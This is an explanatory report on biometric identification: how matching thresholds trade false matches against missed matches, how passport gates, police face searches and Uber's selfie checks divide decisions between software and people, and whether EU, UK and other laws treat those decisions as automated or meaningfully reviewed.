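# Automated and Assisted Decisions in Biometric Identification, and Whether Human Oversight Works

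## How biometric matching works and where a person enters it

Biometric identification uses bodily traits such as the face, fingerprints or iris to establish who somebody is. Police forces use it to look for suspects, border agencies to admit travellers, and companies to confirm that the person using an account is its owner. The software compares two samples and measures how alike they are. An organisation can then let the software decide whether the samples come from the same person and what should happen to that person, or it can leave those decisions to its staff. Most organisations that use face recognition say that their staff decide and the system only assists them.

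### From a face to a score

Suppose a man walks past a police camera. The software finds his face in the picture and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face's features. Each algorithm has its own kind of template. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, a force that changes its algorithm has to build new templates from the original photographs.

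The software then compares the man's template with a stored one and computes a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold that someone chose in advance, the system reports a possible match; otherwise it reports nothing. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the threshold in some live police systems. That figure is a point on one algorithm's scale, not a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same man. Another algorithm's scale may run into the thousands.

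In verification, the system compares a person with one stored template (one-to-one), for example to check that a traveller is the holder of the passport they present. In identification, there is no claimed identity to check, so the system compares the unknown person's image, called the probe, with every record on a watchlist or in a reference database (one-to-many). Each additional record increases the chance that a stranger will look similar enough to match.

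Both tasks can produce two kinds of error. A false match links images of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two images of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these false positives and false negatives. At a border, a false match lets an impostor through, while a missed match delays the passport's rightful owner. In a police search, a false match points to the wrong person, and a missed match leaves the suspect unidentified.

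### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

Two images of the same person tend to score high, and images of two different people tend to score low, but the ranges can overlap. A threshold in the overlap rejects some genuine pairs and accepts some pairs of different people. Raising the threshold can only remove candidates, so false matches fall and missed matches rise. Lowering it does the reverse.

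The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) quantifies this for the algorithm used by the Police National Database, the store of custody photographs that British police forces share. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody images. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were on file and 3,914 for people who were not.

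| Threshold | Person on file: found | Person on file: missed | Person not on file: search returns a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The lower the threshold, the more false matches come with each additional correct one. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5% of the people on file and adds almost no false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 finds another 0.8%, and at 0.70 about a third of searches for someone who is not on file return a false match. Error rates at the same threshold also differ between groups. At 0.80, the false match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects overall, and 9.9% for Black women.

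A better algorithm can reduce the overlap between scores for genuine pairs and scores for strangers or, on easy pictures, remove it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results on the same image set for the replacement algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has bought. The lowest score for a genuine pair was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between them produced no errors of either kind. However, the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, and grainy frames from a shop camera could easily make the two ranges overlap again.

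Police have already made this trade-off with the older algorithm. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of its uneven error rates in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Both percentages include correct and incorrect candidates, so they do not measure how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed. The lower threshold returns more incorrect candidates, and the forces depend on a reviewer, the person who checks the results before anyone acts, to reject them.

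### Two decisions under one name

The phrase "a human decides" can refer to two decisions. The match decision is whether two images show the same person. The action decision comes later and is whether to stop, arrest, refuse or exclude that person. The UK government argues in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the technology "is not automated decision making" because officers and trained operators always decide "whether and how" to use a suggested match, a phrase that covers both decisions.

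Accepting a match and deciding what to do about it are separate decisions, as London's figures for live facial recognition show. POST reports 2,077 alerts by the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and 962 arrests. Officers evidently do not arrest everyone the system correctly recognises. Some people are on a watchlist because they are missing, or because the police want to check whether they are obeying a court order, so an officer can accept the match and find no reason for an arrest. This discretion concerns only the action, and an officer may weigh carefully whether to arrest someone without ever having questioned whether it is the right person.

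Four common arrangements divide the two decisions differently.

### A passport gate that opens by itself

At a British passport gate, the traveller puts a passport on a reader and looks at a screen. The gate photographs the traveller's face and compares it with the image on the passport's chip, a process called verification. If the faces match and no other check finds a problem, the doors open.

Under the Home Office's *Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2019*, visitors from the United States, Japan and five other countries obtain six months' leave to enter by walking through the gates, "with no authorisation by an immigration officer", according to the explanatory note. For these travellers, the machine makes the match decision and the action decision together. The rule is still in force, and in 2026 the government opened the gates to 8 and 9 year olds.

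Officers still work around the gates. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), by the UK's independent chief inspector of borders, describes three roles. A roving officer watches the queue, a monitoring officer supervises the gates on a screen and can intervene to some extent, and a referrals officer deals in person with travellers the gates have not accepted. Border Force, which runs the gates, insists in its procedures that the monitoring officer is not a "machine minder". It gives this officer the same safeguarding, customs, vulnerability and counterterrorism duties as an officer at a manual desk, but does not list comparing every face with its passport a second time.

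So the human check mainly corrects wrongful rejections. A traveller whose appearance has changed since the passport photograph may fail the comparison, as the government explains in *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, and is then sent to an officer who can correct the mistake. Many referrals have other causes, such as a damaged chip or a missing digital permission. If the gate accepts an impostor, no step in the process refers that person to an officer, so an officer would have to notice something unprompted.

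In a three-week trial at Manchester Airport in October 2025, e-gates matched British travellers against government databases without requiring a passport, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*. A traveller who presents no document makes no explicit claim to an identity, so the task is closer to identification than a passport check is.

### A live alert that an officer checks

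Before live facial recognition begins, people decide whom to put on the watchlist, where to put the camera and where to set the threshold. The process is then automatic until the alert. A camera captures faces, the software builds templates and compares them with the watchlist, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) describes this sequence for searches at UK ports for people who have returned in breach of a deportation order or are wanted by the courts for immigration crimes.

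A trained member of staff then judges whether the match is accurate and decides whether to send officers, who make further checks and decide what to do. In the College of Policing's arrangement, the officer on the ground makes the assessment, with support from the operator at the screen. Either way, staff have two chances to correct a false match, first when they compare the pictures and again when an officer meets the person, who can speak and produce documents. The alert alone is not enough for an arrest, because the officer must have reasonable grounds.

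When the system misses someone on the watchlist, it produces no alert for an officer to review. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, the system has an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist at the settings police use, so it misses roughly one in nine of the people on the list who walk past. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also give staff more false alerts to deal with. For this reason, Immigration Enforcement warns against focusing on the detection rate alone.

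Official accuracy figures do not measure the human contribution separately. The College of Policing defines "application accuracy" as the combined accuracy of the technology and the person in the loop, and measures it by two rates. The first is the share of watchlisted people who trigger an alert. The second, the false alert rate, counts both the alerts that staff dismiss at the screen and those that officers disprove by talking to the person flagged. Both rates would be the same whether a reviewer caught every false alert at the screen or caught none and sent an officer each time.

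### A search after the event

In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator has an image, perhaps from a shop camera, a doorbell or social media, and wants to identify the person in it. The software compares this image, called the probe, with the Police National Database, which holds at least 16.5 million facial images, and returns a list of candidates with the most similar faces first. A trained operator reviews the list and decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence before deciding whether to make an arrest. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month.

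In a search, the threshold is optional. NIST (2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". Without a threshold, the search always returns a full list of candidates. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 such searches, but a search for someone who was not on file also returned a full list of wrong faces. Investigators seldom know beforehand whether the person is on file. The operator therefore has to be able to conclude that none of the faces match, even though they are the most similar ones in a very large collection.

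An older NIST evaluation reported results for searches with and without a human examiner. With the best algorithm of the time and 1.6 million people on file, an examiner prepared to look at 50 candidates needed to look at only three on average before reaching the right one. The same software could also run "lights-out", with a high threshold and no examiner. When set to allow one false candidate for every two searches, it found 89% of the people it searched for.

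In the new national service, the algorithm selects the few faces that the operator sees. It shapes the decision before the operator begins if it ranks a suspect too low to be shown or ranks a stranger first. The Home Office promises in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm", which is fair only as a description of the final match decision.

In officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone during a street encounter and runs the same kind of search. The system may return a short list of candidates; the National Physical Laboratory assumed up to six in its tests. Within minutes, the same officer judges whether any candidate is the person standing there and decides what to do next. A false match harms the person being photographed, who can at least object, whereas in a retrospective search it harms someone in the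 database who may know nothing about it.

### An app that locks an account

Uber asks its drivers and couriers for a selfie at irregular intervals and compares it with their profile photograph, to stop people from sharing or renting out accounts. This is again a one-to-one comparison. Uber writes in *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) that after a mismatch the account "is temporarily blocked from going online" and that deactivation may follow a review. It also promises that trained agents complete a review "before any action is taken on the account". These statements are hard to reconcile unless Uber does not count a temporary block as an action, though a driver in the middle of a shift certainly would. Most likely, software decides whether the photographs match and whether to block the account temporarily, and a person reviews the case before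 the account is permanently deactivated.

Uber took a similar position in Britain in 2021, insisting that it deactivated no account without a human examining the automated decision (ITV News, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). It would not disclose how often the technology made errors, so an outsider cannot tell how much those humans had to correct. Uber had earlier attributed most mismatches to unclear profile photographs, which suggests that the typical error was failing to match the account's real owner.

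Uber's *Identity verification* (2020) describes an arrangement in which British couriers could choose between photo-comparison software and a human specialist. The specialist compared the two photographs directly. In the other arrangements, a person usually becomes involved after the software has given its answer.

### Fingerprints, and the question

Fingerprint searches follow the same pattern as face searches. The probe is a print of unknown origin, the software ranks stored prints by similarity, and an examiner usually compares the ridges of the leading candidates with those of the probe. NIST tests one-to-many fingerprint software alongside its face tests, according to slides by its researcher Patrick Grother.

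A person thus has some part in all of these systems, but the legal question is whether that part was meaningful, and the practical question is what the person adds. One reviewer studies the two images, forms an opinion and rejects the pair if it shows two different people. Another sees that the system has found a match, finds the faces similar because the software selected them for similarity, and approves. Both reviewers have the same role, and when the software is right, as it often is, they leave the same record. Only the cases in which the software was wrong can show whether a reviewer checks its results or just repeats them.

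## When the law counts a decision as automated

European data protection law protects people against serious decisions that a machine makes alone. If a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, most of this protection no longer applies. An organisation that uses face recognition therefore has a legal reason, as well as a public relations one, to say that its staff make the decisions.

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the equivalent for police and other authorities that process data to fight crime. Britain kept versions of both when it left the EU and has since changed them.

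### The elements of the rule

Article 22 gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU separated this into three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading judgment on the article. The article applies only if a case meets all three.

There must be a decision, a word the GDPR does not define. The Court reads it broadly, to include any measure with effects serious enough to meet the rest of the test. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, cites the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who thinks it is enough that someone takes a particular stance towards a person, with binding effects. This easily covers a gate that does not let someone through. An alert that flags a passer-by as a wanted person is a harder case, because the officers who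 receive it don't have to act.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, meaning that no one took a meaningful part in the decision about this particular person. Choosing the watchlist and the threshold for a live system does not count as taking part, because people do this before the passer-by appears and know nothing about him.

Finally, the decision must have serious effects. Joint guidelines by Europe's data protection regulators list refusal of entry to a country as an example of a legal effect. Other effects can be significant enough if they last a long time, exclude the person, or considerably change their circumstances or choices. An arrest clearly qualifies, but a two-minute conversation with an officer probably does not.

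A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court treats the article as a prohibition, so the person does not have to object first. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the system's logic.

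The GDPR further restricts automated decisions based on "special categories" of data, which include biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Such decisions require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Uber, for example, could not justify an automated decision based on its selfie check just by arguing that it needs the check to run its contracts with drivers. It would probably have to rely on consent, which is valid only if people are free to refuse. Uber made refusal more realistic for British couriers by letting them choose between the software and a human specialist.

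Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts much the same decisions but allows fewer exceptions. Member states must prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Consent and contracts are not exceptions. The legal effect must also be "adverse", a word that Article 22 does not use. Palmiotto, following Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, concludes that the GDPR therefore covers favourable decisions too. On this reading, letting someone through a passport gate can be an automated decision under the GDPR, but Article 11 does not apply when a police camera scans a passer-by and raises no alert.

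Oddly, someone locked out by software alone can demand human review, but someone misidentified by both the software and a conscientious reviewer has no equivalent right to a second reviewer under these articles, because a human has already taken part. That person has to rely on the general duty to keep data accurate and on the ordinary law of arrest.

Article 22 may change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise text then appeared to omit the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October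 2026. Talks with the European Parliament come next, and Article 22 keeps its current wording until they produce a law.

### When a person's part is only a token

Under the European guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Employing somebody just to press a button therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

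*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, develops this test in more detail for organisations that have to design a human check. It applies to both Article 22 and Article 11. Its four-part framework covers the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. The final version, released in July 2025, kept this framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

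Under the first heading, the regulator asks what a person can take into account that an algorithm cannot. An algorithm may rank a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, while a colleague would see that the worker had been at the dentist. Reviewers can add such context only if they have information the software lacks or are free to get it. The regulator warns that if reviewers have no room for such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated.

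This criterion does not fit face matching well. An operator who compares a probe with a candidate often has only the two pictures the software has already compared. The operator may notice a scar or the shape of an ear, but is still judging the same evidence. An officer who meets the person can ask for a name, look at documents and judge height and age. An investigator can check whether the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. By the Dutch criteria, these later checks are easier to defend as meaningful than the comparison at the screen, though only that comparison directly tests whether the faces match.

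The heading on technology and design covers the interface, the amount and order of the information, the effects of routine, and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. People find it hard to dispute a precise number. In one of the regulator's examples, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership qualities, but starts to question that judgment because an algorithm has given the candidate 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. A reviewer who feels that two faces are different but sees a high similarity score beside them is in much the same position.

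The process has to give reviewers enough time, a reasonable workload, support, and the authority to disagree. Governance covers training, testing and monitoring. The regulator says that its list is not a checklist and that human judgement has its own biases.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests practical steps that could help an organisation show that its reviewers meet this standard. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions and offers the checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance. The steps include recording every override, limiting each operator's workload per shift, and stating in the job description that the operator may overrule the system. The checklist also suggests planting deliberate errors and measuring whether operators catch them.

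The planted errors would be the most informative, since they show what a reviewer does when the software is wrong. The EDPS also warns against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says an organisation should fix it first.

### What Uber could not show

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not properly explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had talked to the drivers before the decision. The deactivations therefore counted as automated, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

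The court ruled on the review of fraud accusations, not on the accuracy of Uber's face checks or on whether a temporary block after a failed selfie is an automated decision. But its reasoning about reviewers would apply equally to the staff who look at a photo mismatch before a permanent deactivation. Uber could not satisfy such a court just by promising that "trained agents" carry out this review. It would have to explain what the agents know, what they look at and whether they hear from the driver.

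### When the score is already the decision

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, whereas *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, concerned a score that one company produces and another uses. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives lenders the result. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked the agency to explain. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

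The Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The word "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. The score had a serious effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role", and Article 22 applied to SCHUFA and potentially to the bank as well.

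The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it could not do so because it had never seen the formula. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

A face match can involve a similar division of labour. One company writes the algorithm, a police unit runs it, and an officer from another unit makes the arrest. Whether SCHUFA applies depends first on what the arresting officer receives. In a retrospective search, the officer normally receives a match that an operator has confirmed. If the operator's review was meaningful, the match is partly human work and the analogy fails. A live alert is closer to SCHUFA's score, because the software produces it alone and sends it straight to people who may act on it.

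Those people must also draw strongly on the alert, and the bank's statistic is a poor guide to whether they do. A clerk can't check whether a customer will repay a loan next year, so when a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, it is evidently relying on the score. A reviewer can check a face match when the alert arrives. All but ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, so a perfect reviewer who checked each one independently would have agreed with the software 99.5% of the time, and one who approved everything would have agreed 100% of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers rely on the alert. A court would have to ask how they work, or what they did with the ten false alerts.

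The arrest figures are more helpful to the police, because fewer than half of those alerts led to an arrest. An alert therefore did not determine an arrest in the way that a low score determined a refusal, but it may still have determined who was stopped. The dispute would then be about whether the stop was serious enough. That is doubtful for a quick look at a driving licence and more plausible for a search, handcuffs or an hour in a police van.

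There are also legal obstacles to applying SCHUFA to police matching. The Court was interpreting the GDPR, while police matching falls under the Directive. Both laws use the same phrase about solely automated processing, so the reasoning could carry over. But Palmiotto points out that the Directive gives people weaker transparency rights, so the gap that concerned the judges is harder to demonstrate. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because the judgment came after Brexit. Palmiotto also regards SCHUFA as a clear-cut case, in which the facts showed that the bank had no real discretion, and expects the idea of a determining role to be harder to apply elsewhere.

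The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use algorithms to select people for inspection without specific legislation if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and the selection leads to a meaningful human assessment. The person must face no consequences until after that assessment. By analogy, an alert is acceptable when an officer compares the pictures carefully before deciding whether to approach. If officers surround a man before looking at the pictures, he has already suffered a consequence of the software's output alone.

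The SCHUFA ruling therefore probably does not make a live alert an automated decision if staff really check it before acting. If they don't, a detained person has a decent argument that the alert was an automated decision, but it is no stronger than the argument that the human check was a token one. The ruling would make the most difference if a private supplier sent matches to customers who routinely acted on them, as lenders did with SCHUFA's scores.

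### Other places to draw the line

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the domestic version of Article 22 and wrote the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Comparing two faces to establish identity is not obviously profiling, so this factor may not help much with biometric systems.

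The Act also lets organisations make automated decisions using ordinary personal data without relying on one of the three old exceptions, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This change does not cover special-category data, so automated decisions based on face recognition remain subject to restrictions much like the old ones. Parallel rules for the police cover decisions with adverse effects.

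The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses much the same standard as its European counterparts in its guidance on AI. Reviewers must interpret and weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Routinely applying the recommendations does not meet the standard. To establish that police face recognition "is not automated decision making" under this standard, the government must show what officers do in the process, and not only that they are involved.

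California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology meets this definition if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by supplying a key factor in it. That would have been close to the SCHUFA test, but the state's privacy agency dropped this wording. The rules apply to businesses' decisions about matters such as lending, housing and work, so they could cover a driver's suspension from an app but not a police search.

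Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a much wider definition, covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a department. The department must rate the system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and its duties increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive applies to administrative decisions by federal institutions, so it does not cover a search by a city's police force.

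Under the Canadian approach, the duties apply whether or not the reviewer is paying attention, so no one has to settle that question, which is the hardest factual one. The drawback is that a tool with only a minor role in a decision may still require assessments and paperwork. The European approach exempts such tools, but it gives organisations a strong incentive to describe every system as assistance.

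### One process, several labels

Palmiotto objects that a single label for a whole process obscures what the software does within it. She draws on Derya Ozkul's research into European migration and asylum systems, where software usually took over only part of officials' work. Palmiotto distinguishes between solely automated decisions, automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

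Triage sorts cases and determines how officials will handle them. Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. It defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But applicants at the higher levels faced closer scrutiny, and those of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer.

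Software can choose whom officials investigate, even when officials take every step that follows. Another Home Office tool flagged possible sham marriages, and officials then interviewed the couples, visited their homes or delayed their weddings for up to seventy days.

Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Palmiotto's example is a face comparison used in the case of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, who had obtained refugee status in Canada as Somalis. A Canadian tribunal later took that status away after concluding that they were Kenyans who had entered on study permits under other names. Its main evidence was a photo comparison made with face recognition software. The sisters challenged the comparison's reliability, citing research on higher error rates for darker-skinned women, and the Federal Court found the tribunal's decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

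These labels describe an output and how people use it, so one process can have several. In a police search, the software first ranks millions of records and shows the operator a few, which is a form of triage. A confirmed candidate gives an investigator a suspect. If the case reaches court, the same match may become evidence. "Assisted decision" fairly describes the arrest, but nobody reviewed the faces that the software ranked too low to show.

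The distinction also matters because older law already applies to each use. Suspicion must be reasonable and specific to the individual, whether a person or a machine produced it. The accused must be able to see and challenge the evidence. Dutch courts have refused to accept a face recognition hit as sufficient evidence by itself, according to the AI Justice Atlas, and they did not need to find that anyone had made an automated decision.

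The EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to automated analysis of phone and airline data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it required a person to individually re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against someone. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it added that states must give the reviewing authorities the staff and resources to do this. Both cases concerned the use of data to find likely terrorists or serious criminals, not face matching, but the court required human review because automated analysis makes mistakes, as face searches also do. For some biometric matches, the EU's AI Act goes further and requires two people to verify the result.

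The test of meaningful involvement still applies alongside Palmiotto's categories. Palmiotto places suspicion outside Article 22 because an official decides, "at least formally", whether to act. Calling the output "suspicion" helps identify which decision to examine, but if the official in fact follows every flag, the label does not settle whether that decision was automated.

### The four arrangements

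The two possible outcomes at the passport gate need different labels. When the gate opens for a visitor, it grants six months' leave to enter, which is a legal status, with no officer involved. The EU designed its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, to work in the same way. It grants applications automatically when its checks find nothing and sends the others to an official. The case for a legal effect is weaker for a British citizen, who already has the right to enter and gains only convenience from the gate.

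Uber's temporary blocks and permanent deactivations also need to be assessed separately. The temporary block seems to happen without a human, so whether the law counts it as an automated decision depends mainly on how long the driver is out of work. Permanent deactivation clearly has a serious enough effect, so its status depends on the quality of the human review, which is in doubt.

The table uses the common European test. The British rules differ in their exceptions, but they ask the same question about meaningful involvement.

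| Arrangement and outcome | Human part before the effect | Use of the output | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport gate admits a visitor who needs leave to enter | None in the ordinary case | Solely automated decision | Automated, with the 2019 Order as legal authority |
| Passport gate sends a traveller to an officer | The officer examines the traveller and decides | Triage | Assisted |
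| Live alert leads to a stop or an arrest | Staff compare the images; an officer speaks to the person | Suspicion | Assisted if these checks are real; arguably automated if staff detain people on the alert alone |
| Retrospective search leads to an arrest | An operator reviews the candidates; an investigator considers other evidence | Triage, then suspicion, and possibly evidence | Assisted if the operator can reject every candidate and the investigator does not simply adopt the match |
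| App blocks an account temporarily | Apparently none | Solely automated decision, if the effect is serious enough | Probably automated if the driver loses substantial work |
| App deactivates an account permanently | An agent reviews the mismatch | Suspicion or evidence | Assisted only if the company can show that the review was more than symbolic |

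## The case for human oversight as the main safeguard, and the rules built on it

The data protection test requires only that a reviewer take a meaningful part in a decision, and a reviewer can do that and still get it wrong. Defenders of police face recognition usually go further and claim that a trained person will catch the system's mistakes before they hurt anybody. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, made this claim when the British government opened a consultation on the technology in December 2025. "Every use has a police officer safety net", he said in *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics*, and the officer is there to check the identification and prevent miscarriages of justice.

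Basu returned to the point in November 2026, when the government announced plans for new laws. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) quotes Basu's prediction that live facial recognition will catch many more criminals "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one", provided that legal safeguards and independent oversight are in place. This claim is weaker than the first, because the final decision may be only whether to act, whereas an officer serving as a safety net has to check the match itself.

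Ministers also rely on the officer. The Home Office explains in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which has a foreword by the policing minister Sarah Jones, that after a potential match in live use, an officer decides whether to engage with the person.

### The argument at its strongest

The software only measures how alike two images are. Suppose it flags a woman outside a station because she resembles somebody wanted for missing a court date. An officer who talks to her may learn that she has a twin, or that she went to court last week and the watchlist is out of date. A better algorithm would help little with the twin and could not help at all with the outdated watchlist, because the match would be correct and there would still be no reason to arrest her.

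People and algorithms also make different mistakes. A new beard may mislead a person more than it does the software, while a person may notice a scar that the software gave little weight to. If their errors overlap only partly, requiring both to agree will remove some of the false matches that either would have accepted alone. This is the justification for running a system at a low threshold.

Human oversight also means that a person can be held responsible for the decision. A lawyer can cross-examine an officer about an arrest, and a force can discipline the officer. English law already expects officers to think for themselves. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that an order from a superior is not enough. An alert could hardly count for more than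 an order. But the Lords also accepted that an officer's grounds can come from what other people have said, so an alert may well count towards them.

Finally, a wrong match does less damage if it only starts an inquiry. On this view, a face match is an unusually good tip. Detectives have always worked from unreliable tips, such as anonymous calls and half-remembered number plates. These don't all have to be right, because the police are supposed to look for more evidence before they arrest anyone.

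The case for human oversight requires only that reviewers catch some of the software's errors before much harm is done. They don't have to be better than the software at recognising faces. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Using the software without reviewers would leave every false match uncorrected, and if the police stopped using it, they would find fewer of the people they want.

### What has to be true for it to work

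The reviewer has to be competent at comparing strangers' faces. Experience as a police officer doesn't guarantee that skill, especially when software has selected the faces because they look alike.

The reviewer also has to be independent of the machine. A reviewer who knows that the system has reported a match may look for reasons to agree with it, and the review is then no longer a separate check. Even a careful reviewer who doesn't defer to the system may make the same mistake as the software if a blurred picture makes two men look identical.

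Time matters most in live use, because the flagged person is walking away. An operator who searches a database after a crime can study the pictures for longer, unless other searches are waiting.

An operator needs more than a job description to have real authority to reject a match. Colleagues may question an operator who rejects a match and may have let a wanted person go, while one who accepts a false match can blame the system. If a force asks for an explanation only when operators disagree with the software, it gives them an incentive to agree.

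The last condition is corroboration by evidence that does not depend on how the two faces look. An innocent person may really look like the culprit. The software can then wrongly match the two faces, and the operator and the arresting officer can make the same mistake in good faith.

The argument can still hold if one condition fails. An officer who is very bad at comparing faces can still ask for a driving licence. But the claim about different errors depends on competence and independence, and treating a match as a tip is safe only if someone then looks for corroboration. Rules on human oversight can therefore be judged by which of these conditions they secure.

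### Europe's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. The duties are heaviest for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Under the Act's general rule on oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

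Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means finding out who people are, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as passport gates and Uber's selfie check.

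Sending an officer to stop a passer-by is an action, so under the Act's strict wording both people would have to confirm a live alert before anyone approached. The Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is less strict. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. Such a log would prove that two people clicked "confirm", but the check is independent only if the second person did not already know the first one's answer, and the log would not necessarily show that.

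Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police in a country without such a law would still need two people. But the exemption lets governments remove the requirement in areas where a false match can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay in a country. If they do, the rule would mainly bind operators such as shops and stadiums, which already struggle to justify this kind of identification under the GDPR.

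Police in a state that uses the exemption must still follow the rest of the article. They must also follow the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum workload.

### Permission to search, and what a match can justify

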